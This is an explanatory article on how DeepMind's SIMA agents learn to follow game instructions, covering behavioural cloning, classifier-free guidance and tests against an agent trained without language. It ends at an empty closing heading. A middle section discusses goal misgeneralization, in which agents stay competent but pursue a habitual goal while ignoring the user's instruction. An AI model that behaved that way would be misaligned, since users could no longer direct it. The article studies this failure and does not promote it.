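# How SIMA game-playing agents follow instructions and carry skills to new games

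## What SIMA agents are, and how an agent can act well while ignoring its instruction

SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) is a family of AI agents from Google DeepMind that play 3D video games by following instructions in ordinary language. A user types an instruction such as "climb the ladder" or "open the map", and the agent watches the screen and sends keyboard and mouse inputs until the task is done. DeepMind announced the first agent, now called SIMA 1, in March 2024. SIMA 2, built around one of Google's Gemini models, followed in November 2025.

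DeepMind wants both SIMA agents to do what the user asks in many games, rather than play for points, and to manage at least the common skills in games they have never played. An evaluation therefore has to check whether an agent's behaviour depends on the instruction or just follows what players usually do in a similar scene. It also has to check how much of what the agent learned in one set of games still works in another. The first check is easy to get wrong because an agent can score well without reading its instruction.

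### What goes in and what comes out

SIMA 1 takes two inputs, the images on the screen and the user's instruction, and acts only through the keyboard and mouse. According to Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024), it needs neither the game's source code nor an API, a programming interface through which other software could control the game.

SIMA 2 works through nearly the same channel. According to *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), the agent receives a stream of 720p colour frames and outputs presses of 96 keyboard keys, mouse clicks and small relative mouse movements. The model writes text in a fixed format, and ordinary software turns that text into key presses. The text can also include a reply to the user or internal reasoning. The agent never gets the game's internal state, such as a list of nearby objects with their coordinates.

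This makes the agent portable, since any game a person can play at a desk has the same controls. It also makes the job harder. To chop down a tree, the agent has to find the tree among the pixels, walk up to it and aim. Instruction grounding means connecting the words of an instruction to the right objects and actions in the world the agent sees.

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports a more spectacular result from the same laboratory. Four Gemini agents started in a new Minecraft world and killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, after 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which they died 605 times. They played by writing 2,783 programs that controlled the characters through Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots. This took impressive planning and programming, but it doesn't show how the same agents would do with only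 the picture and a mouse. Mineflayer programs also can't be used in any other game.

DeepMind used both commercial games and four research environments, which scientists had built for testing agents and could control far better. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024), the technical report on SIMA 1, applies a lesson from large language models, that training on a broad range of data is the most effective way to make progress. Commercial games provide that breadth. A single scene can hold hundreds of objects, and the settings range from a Norse wilderness (Valheim) to a galaxy of computer-generated planets (No Man's Sky) to a world in which the player is a destructive goat (Goat Simulator 3). People play these games with the same controls as the agent, so it can learn from recordings of their play. Its mistakes also do little harm,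 because somebody can restart the game if the agent crashes a spaceship. The researchers hope that what they learn this way will eventually help with robots, whose crashes do more damage.

Using commercial games gives researchers less control. A commercial game keeps running while the agent computes its next action. Each running copy needs a graphics processor, so the team could not run thousands of copies at once, as game researchers often do. The biggest problem for measuring success is that the game has no signal for whether the character has, for example, made a pile of rocks to mark a spot. For some tasks the researchers used software to read the text on the screen, but for many others human judges had to watch videos.

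### The programme up to December 2026

DeepMind has worked with games since it was founded in 2010. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 21 August 2026) traces this work from a network that learned 49 Atari games from raw pixels, through AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, to AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019. All of these systems had to raise a score or beat an opponent, whereas SIMA has to follow a natural-language instruction from the user.

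In March 2024 DeepMind had nine commercial games from eight partner studios and an agent for tasks that take up to about ten seconds. On 13 November 2025 it presented SIMA 2, an agent that could also converse, reason about multi-step goals and improve through its own play. It released SIMA 2 only as a limited research preview, to a small group of academics and game developers. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), lists the agent's remaining weaknesses as very long tasks, a short memory, precise control of mouse and keyboard, and complicated 3D scenes. The technical report came out in December.

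DeepMind will study the first two of those in its next big research environment, EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players share a single universe that has run since 2003. On 6 May 2026 the game's Icelandic developer, until then CCP Games, became independent under the name Fenris Creations and announced a research partnership with DeepMind on long-horizon planning, memory and continual learning, which means acquiring new skills without losing old ones. Fenris Creations (2026) disclosed that Google also took a minority stake in the studio.

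The research begins on an offline copy of EVE Online. According to Moufarek and Bolton, the researchers would later use EVE Frontier, a survival game in which the rules of the world can change, to study how people and agents share a world, and DeepMind would consider the live EVE Online and the shooter EVE Vanguard only once it had mature agents. In these accounts, neither company names the agent that will play, so EVE is a plan for DeepMind's games research in general and has produced no SIMA result so far.

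Job cuts at the studio have also caused trouble for the plan. Fenris announced two rounds in November 2026, mostly on EVE Frontier and EVE Vanguard, according to The Escapist's *EVE Online Studio Fenris Cuts Staff Again, Six Months After No-Layoffs Pledge* (2026). Fenris says all three games will continue, and the cuts had little effect on the core EVE Online team, whose game comes first in the research.

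No SIMA 3 had appeared by early December 2026. The SIMA link on Google DeepMind's home page still leads to SIMA 2.

### Learning to do the usual thing

Each SIMA agent has a policy, a learned rule that turns the instruction and what the agent sees into probabilities over actions. SIMA 1 learned its policy by behavioural cloning. Researchers recorded the screen, the instruction and the key presses while people played, then trained the policy to predict the players' actions. SIMA 2 began with much the same training, followed by reinforcement learning, which is practice with rewards for success.

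Behavioural cloning rewards a policy for predicting the player's next action, not for following the instruction as such. The policy can use any clue to make that prediction, and the image on screen is often enough. For example, a player standing in front of a tree with an axe in hand is probably about to chop. A policy that learns this pattern has acquired a default behaviour, which is something the agent tends to do in a scene whatever the user types, because players usually do it there. Google DeepMind saw this when it trained a version of SIMA 1 without language. It reported that the agent acted in an "appropriate but aimless manner", for instance gathering resources when the task was to walk somewhere.

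Abi Raad and colleagues give an example of why this makes testing hard. An agent that sees a knife, a cutting board and a carrot may well infer the task, "cut the carrot on the cutting board", from the objects alone. If a tester gives that instruction and the agent slices the carrot, the tester learns that the agent can slice carrots, but not whether it used the instruction. Their remedy is to choose scenes that allow many different actions and, ideally, to try several instructions from the same starting state. Such a test measures language conditionality, the degree to which the agent's actions change when the instruction changes and the scene stays the same.

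### How much an instruction can be worth in training

Information theory lets us state the carrot problem exactly. Let O be the observation, G the instruction (the goal) and A the recorded player's action. The usual loss in behavioural cloning, the quantity that training reduces, is the average of −log₂ π(A|O,G), where π(A|O,G) is the probability the policy gave to the player's action. This loss measures, in bits, how improbable the recorded actions were under the policy.

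The best possible policy with access to the instruction gets this loss down to H(A|O,G), the uncertainty about the action that remains when one knows both the scene and the instruction. The best possible policy without the instruction gets down to H(A|O). The gap between them is the conditional mutual information:

I(A;G|O) = H(A|O) − H(A|O,G)

That is the most that language can take off the loss. Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity can also start from the instruction:

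I(A;G|O) = H(G|O) − H(G|O,A) ≤ H(G|O)

The inequality holds because the uncertainty H(G|O,A) cannot be negative. It means that the instruction can improve prediction of the action by at most H(G|O), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If the scene fully determines the instruction, H(G|O) is zero, and a policy that ignores the instruction can reach the same loss as one that uses it. This is a standard identity applied to SIMA's kind of training, not a result from the SIMA papers.

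Now some numbers. Suppose that the training data hold many recordings of one kitchen scene, 90% of them with the instruction "cut the carrot" and 10% with "put the knife away". Then

H(G|O) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

An even split would give 1 bit, and a 99-to-1 split only 0.08. Suppose an agent always cuts the carrot, whatever the instruction, and cuts it well. It succeeds on 90% of trials drawn from the training mix, so it looks like a good agent that makes occasional mistakes. If the two instructions are tested equally often, the same agent succeeds only 50% of the time, no better than if it chose between the two tasks at random.

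(A policy that minimised the loss without language would not quite always cut. It would match the frequencies and cut nine times in ten. If it then acted at random according to those probabilities, it would succeed on 82% of the training mix, and again on 50% of the even test.)

The figure of 0.47 bits slightly overstates how much the instruction helps, because it is the maximum for the whole episode. A task of several seconds involves many predictions about keys and mouse movements, and some of the loss comes from things that no instruction mentions, such as how far this particular player jerked the mouse. If one instruction covers the episode and the game reacts only to the player's inputs, the total reduction in loss from knowing the instruction, summed over all the steps, cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction at the first frame.

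A cloned agent may still learn to follow its user, because half a bit is a real signal that a good learner should find with enough recordings. The bound shows where ignoring the user adds little to the loss. It also gives some reason to doubt the loss as a measure of quality, and SIMA 1 provides evidence for this. Abi Raad and colleagues found that, beyond the most basic skills, the probabilities their agents gave to actions in held-out recordings correlated at most weakly with how well the agents performed. Inattention to language is one possible reason, and small errors that pile up during play are another.

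An agent can also use memory to guess the goal, because O includes more than the current frame. SIMA 1 draws on stored states from earlier moments, and SIMA 2 keeps recent frames and its own written reasoning in its history. Suppose the player in a recording is putting the knife away, and two seconds in, the character is already carrying it towards the drawer. Anyone who remembers those two seconds can predict what comes next, so H(G|O) is close to zero once O includes the history. The instruction was useful when the player turned towards the drawer instead of the carrot. After that, an agent can act well by continuing what it was doing.

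The rule works in training because the history comes from a person who was following the instruction. During play, the history comes from the agent's own actions, so if the agent took the wrong turn at the fork, its history points to the wrong goal and the rule keeps it heading that way. In a related test in the research environments, Abi Raad and colleagues gave the agent one goal, interrupted with another, and checked whether it switched.

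### Competence with the wrong goal

An agent told to put the knife away may instead slice the carrot neatly. AI safety researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) gave an early description of agents that might still avoid obstacles skilfully while navigating to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues argued that this happens when some feature of the environment is correlated with reward during training but not later.

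Langosco and colleagues confined their definition of goal misgeneralization to reinforcement learning, which would leave out SIMA 1. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended it to any way of learning, including imitation. They also required that the model be capable, in the test situation, of carrying out the goal its designers intended. If it isn't, the failure is what Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call capability misgeneralization. Giving an agent a better model of its world to plan with will probably reduce failures of capability, but if the agent is planning towards the wrong goal, the better model may just help it reach that goal more reliably.

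Neither SIMA report uses the term in its main text, but it fits the carrot example if "goal" means a pattern in behaviour rather than a desire. The condition about capability also matters. If the agent never learned to put a knife away, slicing the carrot shows a missing skill. If it easily puts knives away in a kitchen without a carrot, it has the skill but the instruction failed to trigger it.

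The 90/10 kitchen is a slightly imperfect example because one recording in ten contradicts the rule "do what people usually do here", so an agent that always cuts has partly just failed to learn its training data. If every recording of the scene had the same instruction, the usual action and the requested action would always match, and the recordings would give no evidence about which of the two the designers wanted.

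## SIMA 1: turning instructions into keyboard and mouse actions

The worlds people played in and who chose their goals help determine whether recordings can teach an agent to tell the requested action from the usual one. DeepMind used a wide variety of worlds. Besides Valheim, No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3, the commercial games include Satisfactory, in which the player builds factories on an alien planet, Hydroneer, in which the player digs for gold, and Teardown, in which the player can smash through any wall during a robbery. The team passed over some scientifically interesting games because they were violent.

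The four research environments are plainer than the commercial games. Playhouse generates houses full of objects, where an agent can cook or paint. In Construction Lab the agent builds ramps, bridges and contraptions from interlocking blocks, and in WorldLab it uses simple mechanisms such as sensors and doors. ProcTHOR generates rooms such as offices and libraries, and the team used it mainly to record human play. The published scores cover Playhouse, Construction Lab, WorldLab and four of the commercial games.

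The worlds differ in their graphics, menus and rules, but all are three-dimensional, so people walk, look around and handle objects in every one. DeepMind trained a single agent on nearly all of them, hoping it would learn these skills once and use them everywhere.

### Recording people at play

In one of DeepMind's two main methods for collecting recordings, a person plays freely and somebody adds the instructions afterwards. The SIMA 2 team used the same two methods and had the players annotate their own recordings. *SIMA 2* describes the resulting annotations as "not causally tied" to what the player intended.

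For example, someone playing No Man's Sky might wander over a hill looking for their spaceship, come across a carbon deposit and mine it. An annotator watching the recording might label the whole segment "mine carbon", even though the player spent the first half looking for the spaceship. A policy trained to imitate this recording would learn to associate "mine carbon" with wandering over hills. Labels written in hindsight also make lucky finds look like skill, because the annotator, unlike the player, knew how the search would end.

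The other method uses two people. A "setter" watches the game and gives instructions, and a "solver" controls the keyboard and mouse. The solver hears each instruction before acting, so the instruction can influence what they do, whereas hindsight labels are written afterward in response to the action.

DeepMind had developed this procedure before SIMA. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group recorded 610,608 short episodes in a simulated playroom. The setter received one of 24 prompts, such as to ask the other player to bring an object, and sometimes a further hint, such as to refer to objects by colour. The setter then looked around the room and made up an instruction to fit. The players produced 320,144 different instructions this way.

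Only a small part of the researchers' data came from free play. A year later, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Interactive Agents Team, 2021) gave a reason to be wary of free play, which is that people who choose what to do themselves may fall into a few typical patterns. Many of their actions would then make sense without any instruction. A setter who has to invent an instruction from a prompt will ask for odder things, and the solver's actions make sense only in light of that instruction.

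In setter-solver play, the instruction always comes before the action, but it can still depend on the scene. In SIMA's version, the two people share one view of the game, and a setter who sees an axe and a tree may well ask the solver to chop down the tree. Solo play is useful too, because it needs only one person and captures natural behaviour, and a stretch labelled "mine carbon" does usually end with the player mining carbon. Using both kinds seems sensible, but a large dataset of annotated play may still contain fairly few moments when an instruction led a player to do something unexpected.

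### From the picture to the key press

When a user types "climb the ladder", the agent has to turn that sentence and a picture of the game into mouse movements and key presses while the game keeps running.

The picture goes to two vision models that had already been trained on other data. SPARC had learned to match fine details of images with text, and Phenaki had learned to predict video. The SIMA team trained both further on its recordings, SPARC through behavioural cloning and Phenaki through video prediction, and found in early experiments that the two complemented each other. When the team replaced them with a vision network trained from scratch, the agent did substantially worse overall. The drop varied between environments, and in three of the seven it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

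The sentence goes to a language encoder, a network that turns words into lists of numbers. This one the team trained from scratch.

Transformers then combine the visual features, the encoded instruction and a memory into a compact summary of the situation. A transformer is a neural network that learns which parts of its input to draw on for each calculation, a mechanism known as attention. The memory is a Transformer-XL, a variant that stores its internal states from earlier moments and reuses them later, which helps when, say, the ladder is now hidden behind a wall.

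A policy network turns this summary into a sequence of eight keyboard and mouse actions. The number eight comes from MIA, an earlier agent built by the Interactive Agents Team. MIA received a new picture only every eighth step, and a small network filled in the movements in between. This avoids most of the large network's computation, but the agent reacts slightly late to a new picture or a changed instruction.

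Computation and network transfer also add an unintended delay, during which a commercial game keeps running. If the agent aimed at where the ladder appeared in the picture, it would often miss. The team therefore trained the agent to predict actions for a moment slightly later than the picture it received, and used the same offset during play.

Training combined behavioural cloning with one additional objective, predicting whether the agent had completed its goal. This probably helps with language, because whether a goal is complete depends on what the goal was. For example, a character at the top of a ladder has finished if the user asked it to climb, but not if the user asked for wood.

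For a similar purpose, the two earlier agents were also trained to tell whether an instruction and a picture came from the same episode or from different ones. The Interactive Agents Team needed such additional objectives, and it found that the cloning loss was a poor guide to the agent's performance. Changes to the network that improved its predictions of human actions sometimes made the agent worse, and models that had drastically overfitted their training data sometimes performed better.

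Abi Raad and colleagues focused on instructions that an agent can carry out in under about ten seconds. They reasoned that short tasks are reusable, since a user can combine steps such as "go to the tree" and "chop it down" in many different games.

Errors accumulate in behavioural cloning, which is another reason to keep tasks short. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* cites a theoretical result that if a cloned policy errs at a rate ε per step, its shortfall against the human players can grow as fast as εT², where T is the number of steps. The growth can be quadratic because one mistake may put the agent in a situation that no recording covers, and its performance then suffers for the rest of the task. The paper's agent took 15 actions per second, so a ten-second task would be 150 steps. If each step carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake, 14% of ten-second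 tasks and 59% of one-minute tasks would contain at least one.

### Words the encoder had never seen

SIMA 1's vision models were pretrained on data from outside its games. Its language encoder started with random weights and learned words only from the text attached to recorded play. According to *SIMA 2*, this restricted SIMA 1 to the vocabulary of its annotations.

The restriction arises because such an encoder stores a row of numbers for each word or word fragment. Training adjusts a row only when its word appears in the data, and only in ways that help with the training objectives. If the annotations contain "chop down the tree" thousands of times but never "fell the tree", the row for "fell" keeps its initial random numbers. The two phrases appear in similar contexts in ordinary text, so a model trained on such text would give them similar representations.

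Two forerunners of SIMA 1 had different problems with unfamiliar words. The 2020 agent had a vocabulary of about 550 whole words and replaced every other word with a single "unknown" marker. If neither "teapot" nor "trombone" was in the vocabulary, "lift the teapot" and "lift the trombone" reached the network as the same instruction. MIA instead split its input into word fragments, using a set of 4,000. This keeps most words distinct, but it doesn't give the network the meaning of a new combination of fragments.

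An agent that doesn't know a word in its instruction has to rely on the scene, and its best guess is to do whatever players usually do there. To an observer, this looks the same as an agent disregarding its user. An agent that doesn't know the word needs more language data or a pretrained language model, but more vocabulary won't help if it knows the word and follows the scene anyway.

### Making the instruction count for more

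Researchers had already seen the latter kind of agent in Minecraft. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web. They then tried to make it steerable by training it further on videos with closed captions, so that it could connect what players said with what they did. This worked to some degree, as the agent collected more seeds, wood or dirt when told that it was going to collect them. But when they gave it a crafting window and materials and asked for a particular item, the request made no significant difference to what it made. Asked for a wooden pickaxe when it had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one, which is the better tool and the one players would normally make next.

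In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) built an instruction-following agent on top of VPT for about $60 of computing. They labelled most of the play automatically by treating what happened at the end of each stretch of a recording as the player's goal. The agent received this goal as a numerical summary of the stretch's last 16 frames. A second, smaller model learned from about 2,000 labelled clips, plus machine-generated examples, to translate a typed instruction into such a summary.

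The resulting agent still often ignored its instruction and did what VPT would have done. Lifshitz and colleagues addressed this with classifier-free guidance, a method from image generation that exaggerates the instruction's effect on the action probabilities. SIMA 1 uses the same method.

Developers of image generators similarly wanted pictures to match the request more closely. Many of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. An earlier technique steered this process with a classifier, a separate network that judges what a picture shows, which developers had to train specially on noisy images. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, steered the process without a classifier. They trained a single network to make predictions with or without a label for the picture by blanking out the label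 at random in some of the training examples. When generating a picture, they computed both predictions at each step and moved from the unlabelled one past the labelled one. This made the pictures better but less varied. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion models all adopted the method, according to the survey *Generative Models* (2026).

For an agent the method works on logits, the raw scores that a network gives to the possible actions before a standard formula (the softmax) turns them into probabilities. At each step SIMA 1 computes the logits twice, once with the instruction and once without it, and combines them:

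guided logits = logits(image, instruction) + λ × [logits(image, instruction) − logits(image)]

λ sets the strength of the guidance, and at λ = 0 the agent acts on its ordinary policy. (Some texts on image generation use a scale on which 1 corresponds to SIMA's 0.) Both sets of logits come from the same trained agent. The no-language agent that DeepMind used for comparison is a separate agent that never received instructions, even during training.

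Suppose the agent in the kitchen example is told to "put the knife away" and can only move towards the carrot or turn towards the drawer. The logits for these two actions are (2.0, 0.5) without the instruction and (2.0, 1.5) with it. The instruction raises the drawer's logit by 1.0, but the ordinary policy would still choose the carrot with a probability of 62%. Guidance with λ = 1 adds the difference of (0, 1.0) once more, giving (2.0, 2.5), so the agent would choose the drawer with a probability of 62%. The drawer becomes the more likely choice once λ exceeds 0.5.

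The formula has a neat interpretation in terms of probabilities. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the guided policy is proportional to

π(A|O,G) × [π(A|O,G) / π(A|O)]^λ

If the two policies are consistent with each other, by Bayes' rule the ratio in brackets equals P(G|O,A) / P(G|O). This is the factor by which an onlooker who saw the action would multiply their estimate of the probability that G was the instruction. An onlooker learns little from seeing someone move towards the carrot, because most people in this kitchen do that, but learns more from seeing them turn towards the drawer. Guidance favours actions from which one could guess the instruction, much as a classifier would, but without the need to train one. Ho and Salimans caution that real networks are not guaranteed to be consistent in this way, so the interpretation explains the origin of the method better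 than it predicts what a given agent will do.

Too much guidance does harm, and adding a third action to the example shows one way this can happen. The action is opening the map, with a logit of −4.5 without the instruction and −3.0 with it. The ordinary policy would hardly ever open the map, and the rise of 1.5 points may be just noise in the network. But guidance multiplies noise as well, so once λ exceeds 9, opening the map has the highest score of the three actions.

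Lifshitz and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in Minecraft. They blanked out the goal in 10% of their training examples so that one network could produce both sets of logits. With guidance, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as it did at λ = 0. It did best at a λ of roughly 5 to 7 and got worse above that.

They also compared it with an agent trained without blanking. At λ = 3, the guided agent collected two to three times as many items but travelled about as far. That makes sense if guidance works by overcoming default behaviour. VPT runs around and explores regardless of its instructions, so guidance would have little to overcome when the instruction is to travel.

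### What the ablation found

DeepMind tested guidance by running SIMA 1 without it (λ = 0) in Construction Lab, Playhouse and WorldLab. The agent did noticeably worse than the normal version, but it still clearly outperformed the no-language agent.

These three environments make this a demanding test because outcomes can be checked exactly and many tasks include decoy objects. If an agent told to lift the green cube touches a decoy, the attempt fails immediately. The ablation left out the commercial games, so it doesn't measure how much guidance contributes in a game like Valheim, where the agent could act on more wrong objects but the tests are looser.

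It is a little odd that SIMA 1 needs guidance. The solvers in the recordings presumably did what the setters asked most of the time, so a policy that matched their behaviour perfectly would do the same with λ at zero. The most natural explanation is that cloning gives the policy only a weak incentive to use the instruction, so it can learn what the words mean but give them too little weight. The instruction must have changed the logits, or guidance would have had nothing to enlarge, but often not enough for the requested action to score higher than the usual one.

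Imprecise labels may be part of the problem. If an annotator writes "mine carbon" for ten seconds of play, five of which were aimless, then even a policy that imitates the data perfectly will act aimlessly half the time when a user asks for carbon. In that case, guidance helps by favouring the actions that are more common in recordings labelled "mine carbon" than in others.

Part of the benefit could also be unrelated to language. Ho and Salimans compare guidance to low-temperature sampling, which makes a model choose its most likely outputs more often. An agent that acts less randomly may succeed more often at any task. STEVE-1 offers some evidence that this isn't the full explanation, since acting less randomly should probably have helped with travelling too. For SIMA 1, comparing λ = 0 with the normal setting can't separate the two effects. It would help to also test an unguided agent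 at a lower temperature.

Guidance probably affects the agent's actions most when the agent is choosing a direction. After that, the agent can infer the goal from its memory even without the instruction, so the logits with and without the instruction are nearly the same, and adding a multiple of their difference changes little.

Guidance has no effect when the instruction doesn't change the logits. If they stay at (2.0, 0.5), the difference is zero, and the guided logits are (2.0, 0.5) for every λ. No value of λ will help an agent that never learned to connect "put away" with drawers, or one whose encoder doesn't represent the phrase usefully. In the crafting test by Baker and colleagues, the request had no significant effect on the item, so guidance would have had very little to amplify.

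Guidance also doesn't ensure that the instruction has the right effect. Lifshitz and colleagues report that when they showed STEVE-1 a clip of someone punching a cow as its goal, it might run to the nearest animal and punch that. The goal changed the agent's behaviour, but the agent responded as if any animal would do, and a higher λ would presumably strengthen this behaviour. The agent made fewer such mistakes when they trained it on more data. When asked to look up and punch a tree, a version with less training often looked up and punched the air, while a later one walked over to a tree first.

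Agents sometimes fail because an instruction skips an intermediate step. STEVE-1 almost never built a tower when Lifshitz and colleagues asked for one directly, but it succeeded half the time when they first asked it to gather dirt and then to build. SIMA 1's tasks last ten seconds, so the user likewise has to work out that the agent needs to gather dirt before building a tower.

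## The agent trained without language: does the instruction matter?

DeepMind checked whether SIMA 1 uses its instructions by giving the same tests to the no-language agent, which had learned from recorded play without the text. If that agent had scored nearly as well as SIMA, most of SIMA's apparent obedience would have been default behaviour. The comparison depends on what the tests ask for, though. If they asked only for wood, an agent that always chopped trees would seem obedient.

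### Tests that plausible behaviour should fail

*Modern Video Games as a Testbed for Developing Generalist AI Agents* (Marino, 2024), a talk by a member of the SIMA team, defines a task as a starting state, an instruction and a criterion for success. The team had 1,485 such tasks in seven environments, covering nine categories of skill. They chose what to ask for in the video games by combining a list of common English verbs with verbs that had come up during play and informal testing.

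That was a good choice, because a list of players' most common actions would have favoured default behaviour. The verbs led to some requests that hardly any player would carry out unprompted, such as "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay". Other tasks are more routine. Players of No Man's Sky collect carbon all the time, so an agent might well do it without being asked.

Abi Raad and colleagues tried to make sure an agent couldn't pass a task just by doing something plausible. They looked for scenes that suit several instructions and relied on decoys in the research environments, where touching the wrong object ends the attempt. Without this rule, an agent could eventually satisfy almost any request to pick something up by picking up everything within reach.

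The tasks that replace the goal midway help check whether an agent is inferring the goal from memory, because an agent that continued what it was doing would fail them.

In the commercial games, human judges served much the same purpose as the decoys. The researchers told them to fail an agent that did something irrelevant first, even if it completed the task afterwards. For example, an agent told to go to its ship fails if it stops to mine carbon on the way. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a research kit for the simple survival game Crafter, gets a similar effect from a time limit. For the task of making a stone sword, the agent starts with the materials in hand and has only ten steps, so it runs out of time if it wanders off. Agents that are merely slow also fail under a time limit, but it doesn't require human judges.

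### Three ways of keeping score

In Construction Lab, Playhouse and WorldLab, a program checks the true state of the simulated world. Marino gives the example of a rule that counts a task as done once a marker's height is above zero. The check is exact and fast, but somebody has to decide in advance what counts as success. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Interactive Agents Team, 2022), a study of DeepMind's earlier agents in Playhouse, discusses how high an object has to go to count as lifted, and whether that height should depend on the object. When DeepMind tested people on such tasks for *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the players' idea of a finished task did not always match the program's rule. Some failures may therefore be disagreements about when a task is finished.

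No Man's Sky and Valheim display a lot of on-screen text, so software could detect success in many of their tasks by looking for particular words, such as "raspberries". This method is cheap and avoids subjective judgements, but it works only for events shown in on-screen text.

It also looks like the weakest of the three methods at detecting default behaviour. A message that the character has picked up wood confirms that the agent collected it, but the agent may have done so because of the instruction or because it was standing in a forest. The message also doesn't show what the agent did beforehand. The team sometimes added a check on which keys the agent had pressed, which would help with some tasks. DeepMind later tightened its automatic checks for SIMA 2, and SIMA 1 scored lower on them.

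People who had played the game for at least 16 hours judged the remaining tasks, typically with five raters per video. Humans can assess almost any instruction and notice when an agent gets distracted, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. In the Interactive Agents Team's 2022 study, raters achieved close to 90% balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on true successes and on true failures. If five such raters made mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. But raters probably make the same mistakes on ambiguous tasks, so extra votes help less there.

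DeepMind also tried a test that doesn't require a running game, giving the agent a still image and an instruction such as "jump" and checking which key it pressed. The results did not reliably predict success on longer tasks. An example in the 2022 study shows why the cloning loss is a poor guide. In a T-shaped maze, the only action that matters may be the turn at the junction, and that one action hardly affects a loss averaged over the whole walk.

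### A large gap, and what it establishes

The agent trained without language did much worse than SIMA. Google DeepMind reported each agent's success rate as a percentage of that of an environment specialist, an agent trained on data from only one environment. SIMA averaged about 167%, while the no-language agent scored just above 30%.

The significance tests on this difference were permutation tests, which shuffle the labels "SIMA" and "no language" at random and count how often a gap this large appears. In every test, it appeared in fewer than one in a thousand shuffles (p < 0.001), so luck with the tasks is an unlikely explanation. Luck in training is slightly harder to rule out, because the team trained SIMA three times from different random starting points and the no-language agent only once, but with a gap this large, that probably doesn't matter much.

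In earlier comparisons like this, agents sometimes did better without one of their inputs. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, removed either vision or language from agents meant to use both. One test asked agents to follow written directions through unfamiliar homes. With one common training method, an agent that couldn't see reached its destination 22.1% of the time, against 19.6% for the complete agent. In another test, agents had to walk to the object a question was about, and those not given the question ended up slightly closer (4.11 metres away instead of 4.17). Thomason and colleagues recommended that all new work in the area include such comparisons. DeepMind had done so for SIMA's forerunner, MIA, and it was far from obvious that SIMA would outperform the agent trained without language.

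Abi Raad and colleagues infer from this gap that the agent uses language, and that its tests properly check this because an agent can't pass them through plausible behaviour alone.

SIMA does seem to use language, but the comparison is a little unfair to the no-language agent. That agent learned from recordings in which the players' choices often made no sense without the instruction, so it may have learned to dither. Some of the gap could therefore come from worse training rather than from the missing text during the test. DeepMind could check this easily. SIMA already computes what it would do without an instruction as part of guidance, and setting λ to −1 in the guidance formula makes the agent act on that alone. The test would then compare a single network with and without its instruction.

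The conclusion about the tests holds on average. Marino says more carefully that the tests all depend on language "but to varying degrees" in different environments. Individual tasks can differ even more. *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction* (2023) describes a Minecraft agent given four tasks on grassy plains. When the researchers removed the instruction, its average success rate fell from 55% to 25%, but it still succeeded at harvesting wood 44% of the time, compared with 11% for hunting pigs. The researchers think this is because trees are more common than animals. Harvesting wood in that test is therefore fairly weak evidence that an agent followed its instruction, and hunting a pig is better evidence.

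The same study measured precision, the number of times the agent achieved the specified goal divided by the number of goals of any kind it completed. An agent that chops three trees on its way to the pig succeeds but has low precision. SIMA's strict judges also penalise this behaviour, but they only record a pass or fail, so readers can't tell from the published score how often it happened.

### Why experienced players failed four times in ten

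DeepMind also compared the agents with people on an additional set of tasks in No Man's Sky, ranging from "walk forward" to "use the analysis visor to identify new animals". The human players knew the game and had taken part in the data collection. The same judges rated them without knowing they were human.

The players succeeded 60% of the time, SIMA 34% and the no-language agent 11%.

Sixty per cent is a surprisingly low score for experienced players on such short tasks. They almost certainly understood "recharge the mining beam", but some first opened the starship menu and did things there, which counted as a failure under the rule about irrelevant actions. Some who were told to "mine oxygen" entered analysis mode after scanning. These look like frequent players' habits, and outside a test they would delay a player by a few seconds. Abi Raad and colleagues add that judges disagreed about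 the more ambiguous tasks, so even a perfect player might not get 100%.

The players had default behaviours too. They also helped produce SIMA's training data, and an agent that imitated them perfectly would presumably copy their detours and score about 60%. SIMA's 34% is a bit more than half that score.

### Could default behaviour explain a third of the score?

In No Man's Sky, the no-language agent's success rate was 11/34 of SIMA's, or about 32%. This ratio is only a rough guide to how many of SIMA's successes come from default behaviour.

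The published averages don't show whether the two agents succeeded at the same tasks. Out of every 100 tasks, the no-language agent's 11 successes could all be among SIMA's 34, in which case SIMA might not have needed the instruction for those 11. Or SIMA could have failed all 11, in which case default behaviour of this kind would explain none of SIMA's successes.

SIMA may also be better at default behaviour than the agent trained without language, because instructions could have helped it make sense of its training data. If SIMA ignores an instruction and mines the nearest carbon, for example, it might do so more skilfully than the other agent. The estimate of a third would then be too low.

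The figure also depends on the mix of tasks. It would be higher with more tasks like "walk forward" and lower with more pitchfork tasks. Dividing the relative scores for all seven environments (30 by 167) gives only about 18%. That number is a little dubious too, because it divides one average of ratios by another and needn't match the share in any particular game.

None of this concerns the 66% of attempts that SIMA failed, and those matter more for whether a user can direct the agent.

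### Failing at the task or succeeding at another one

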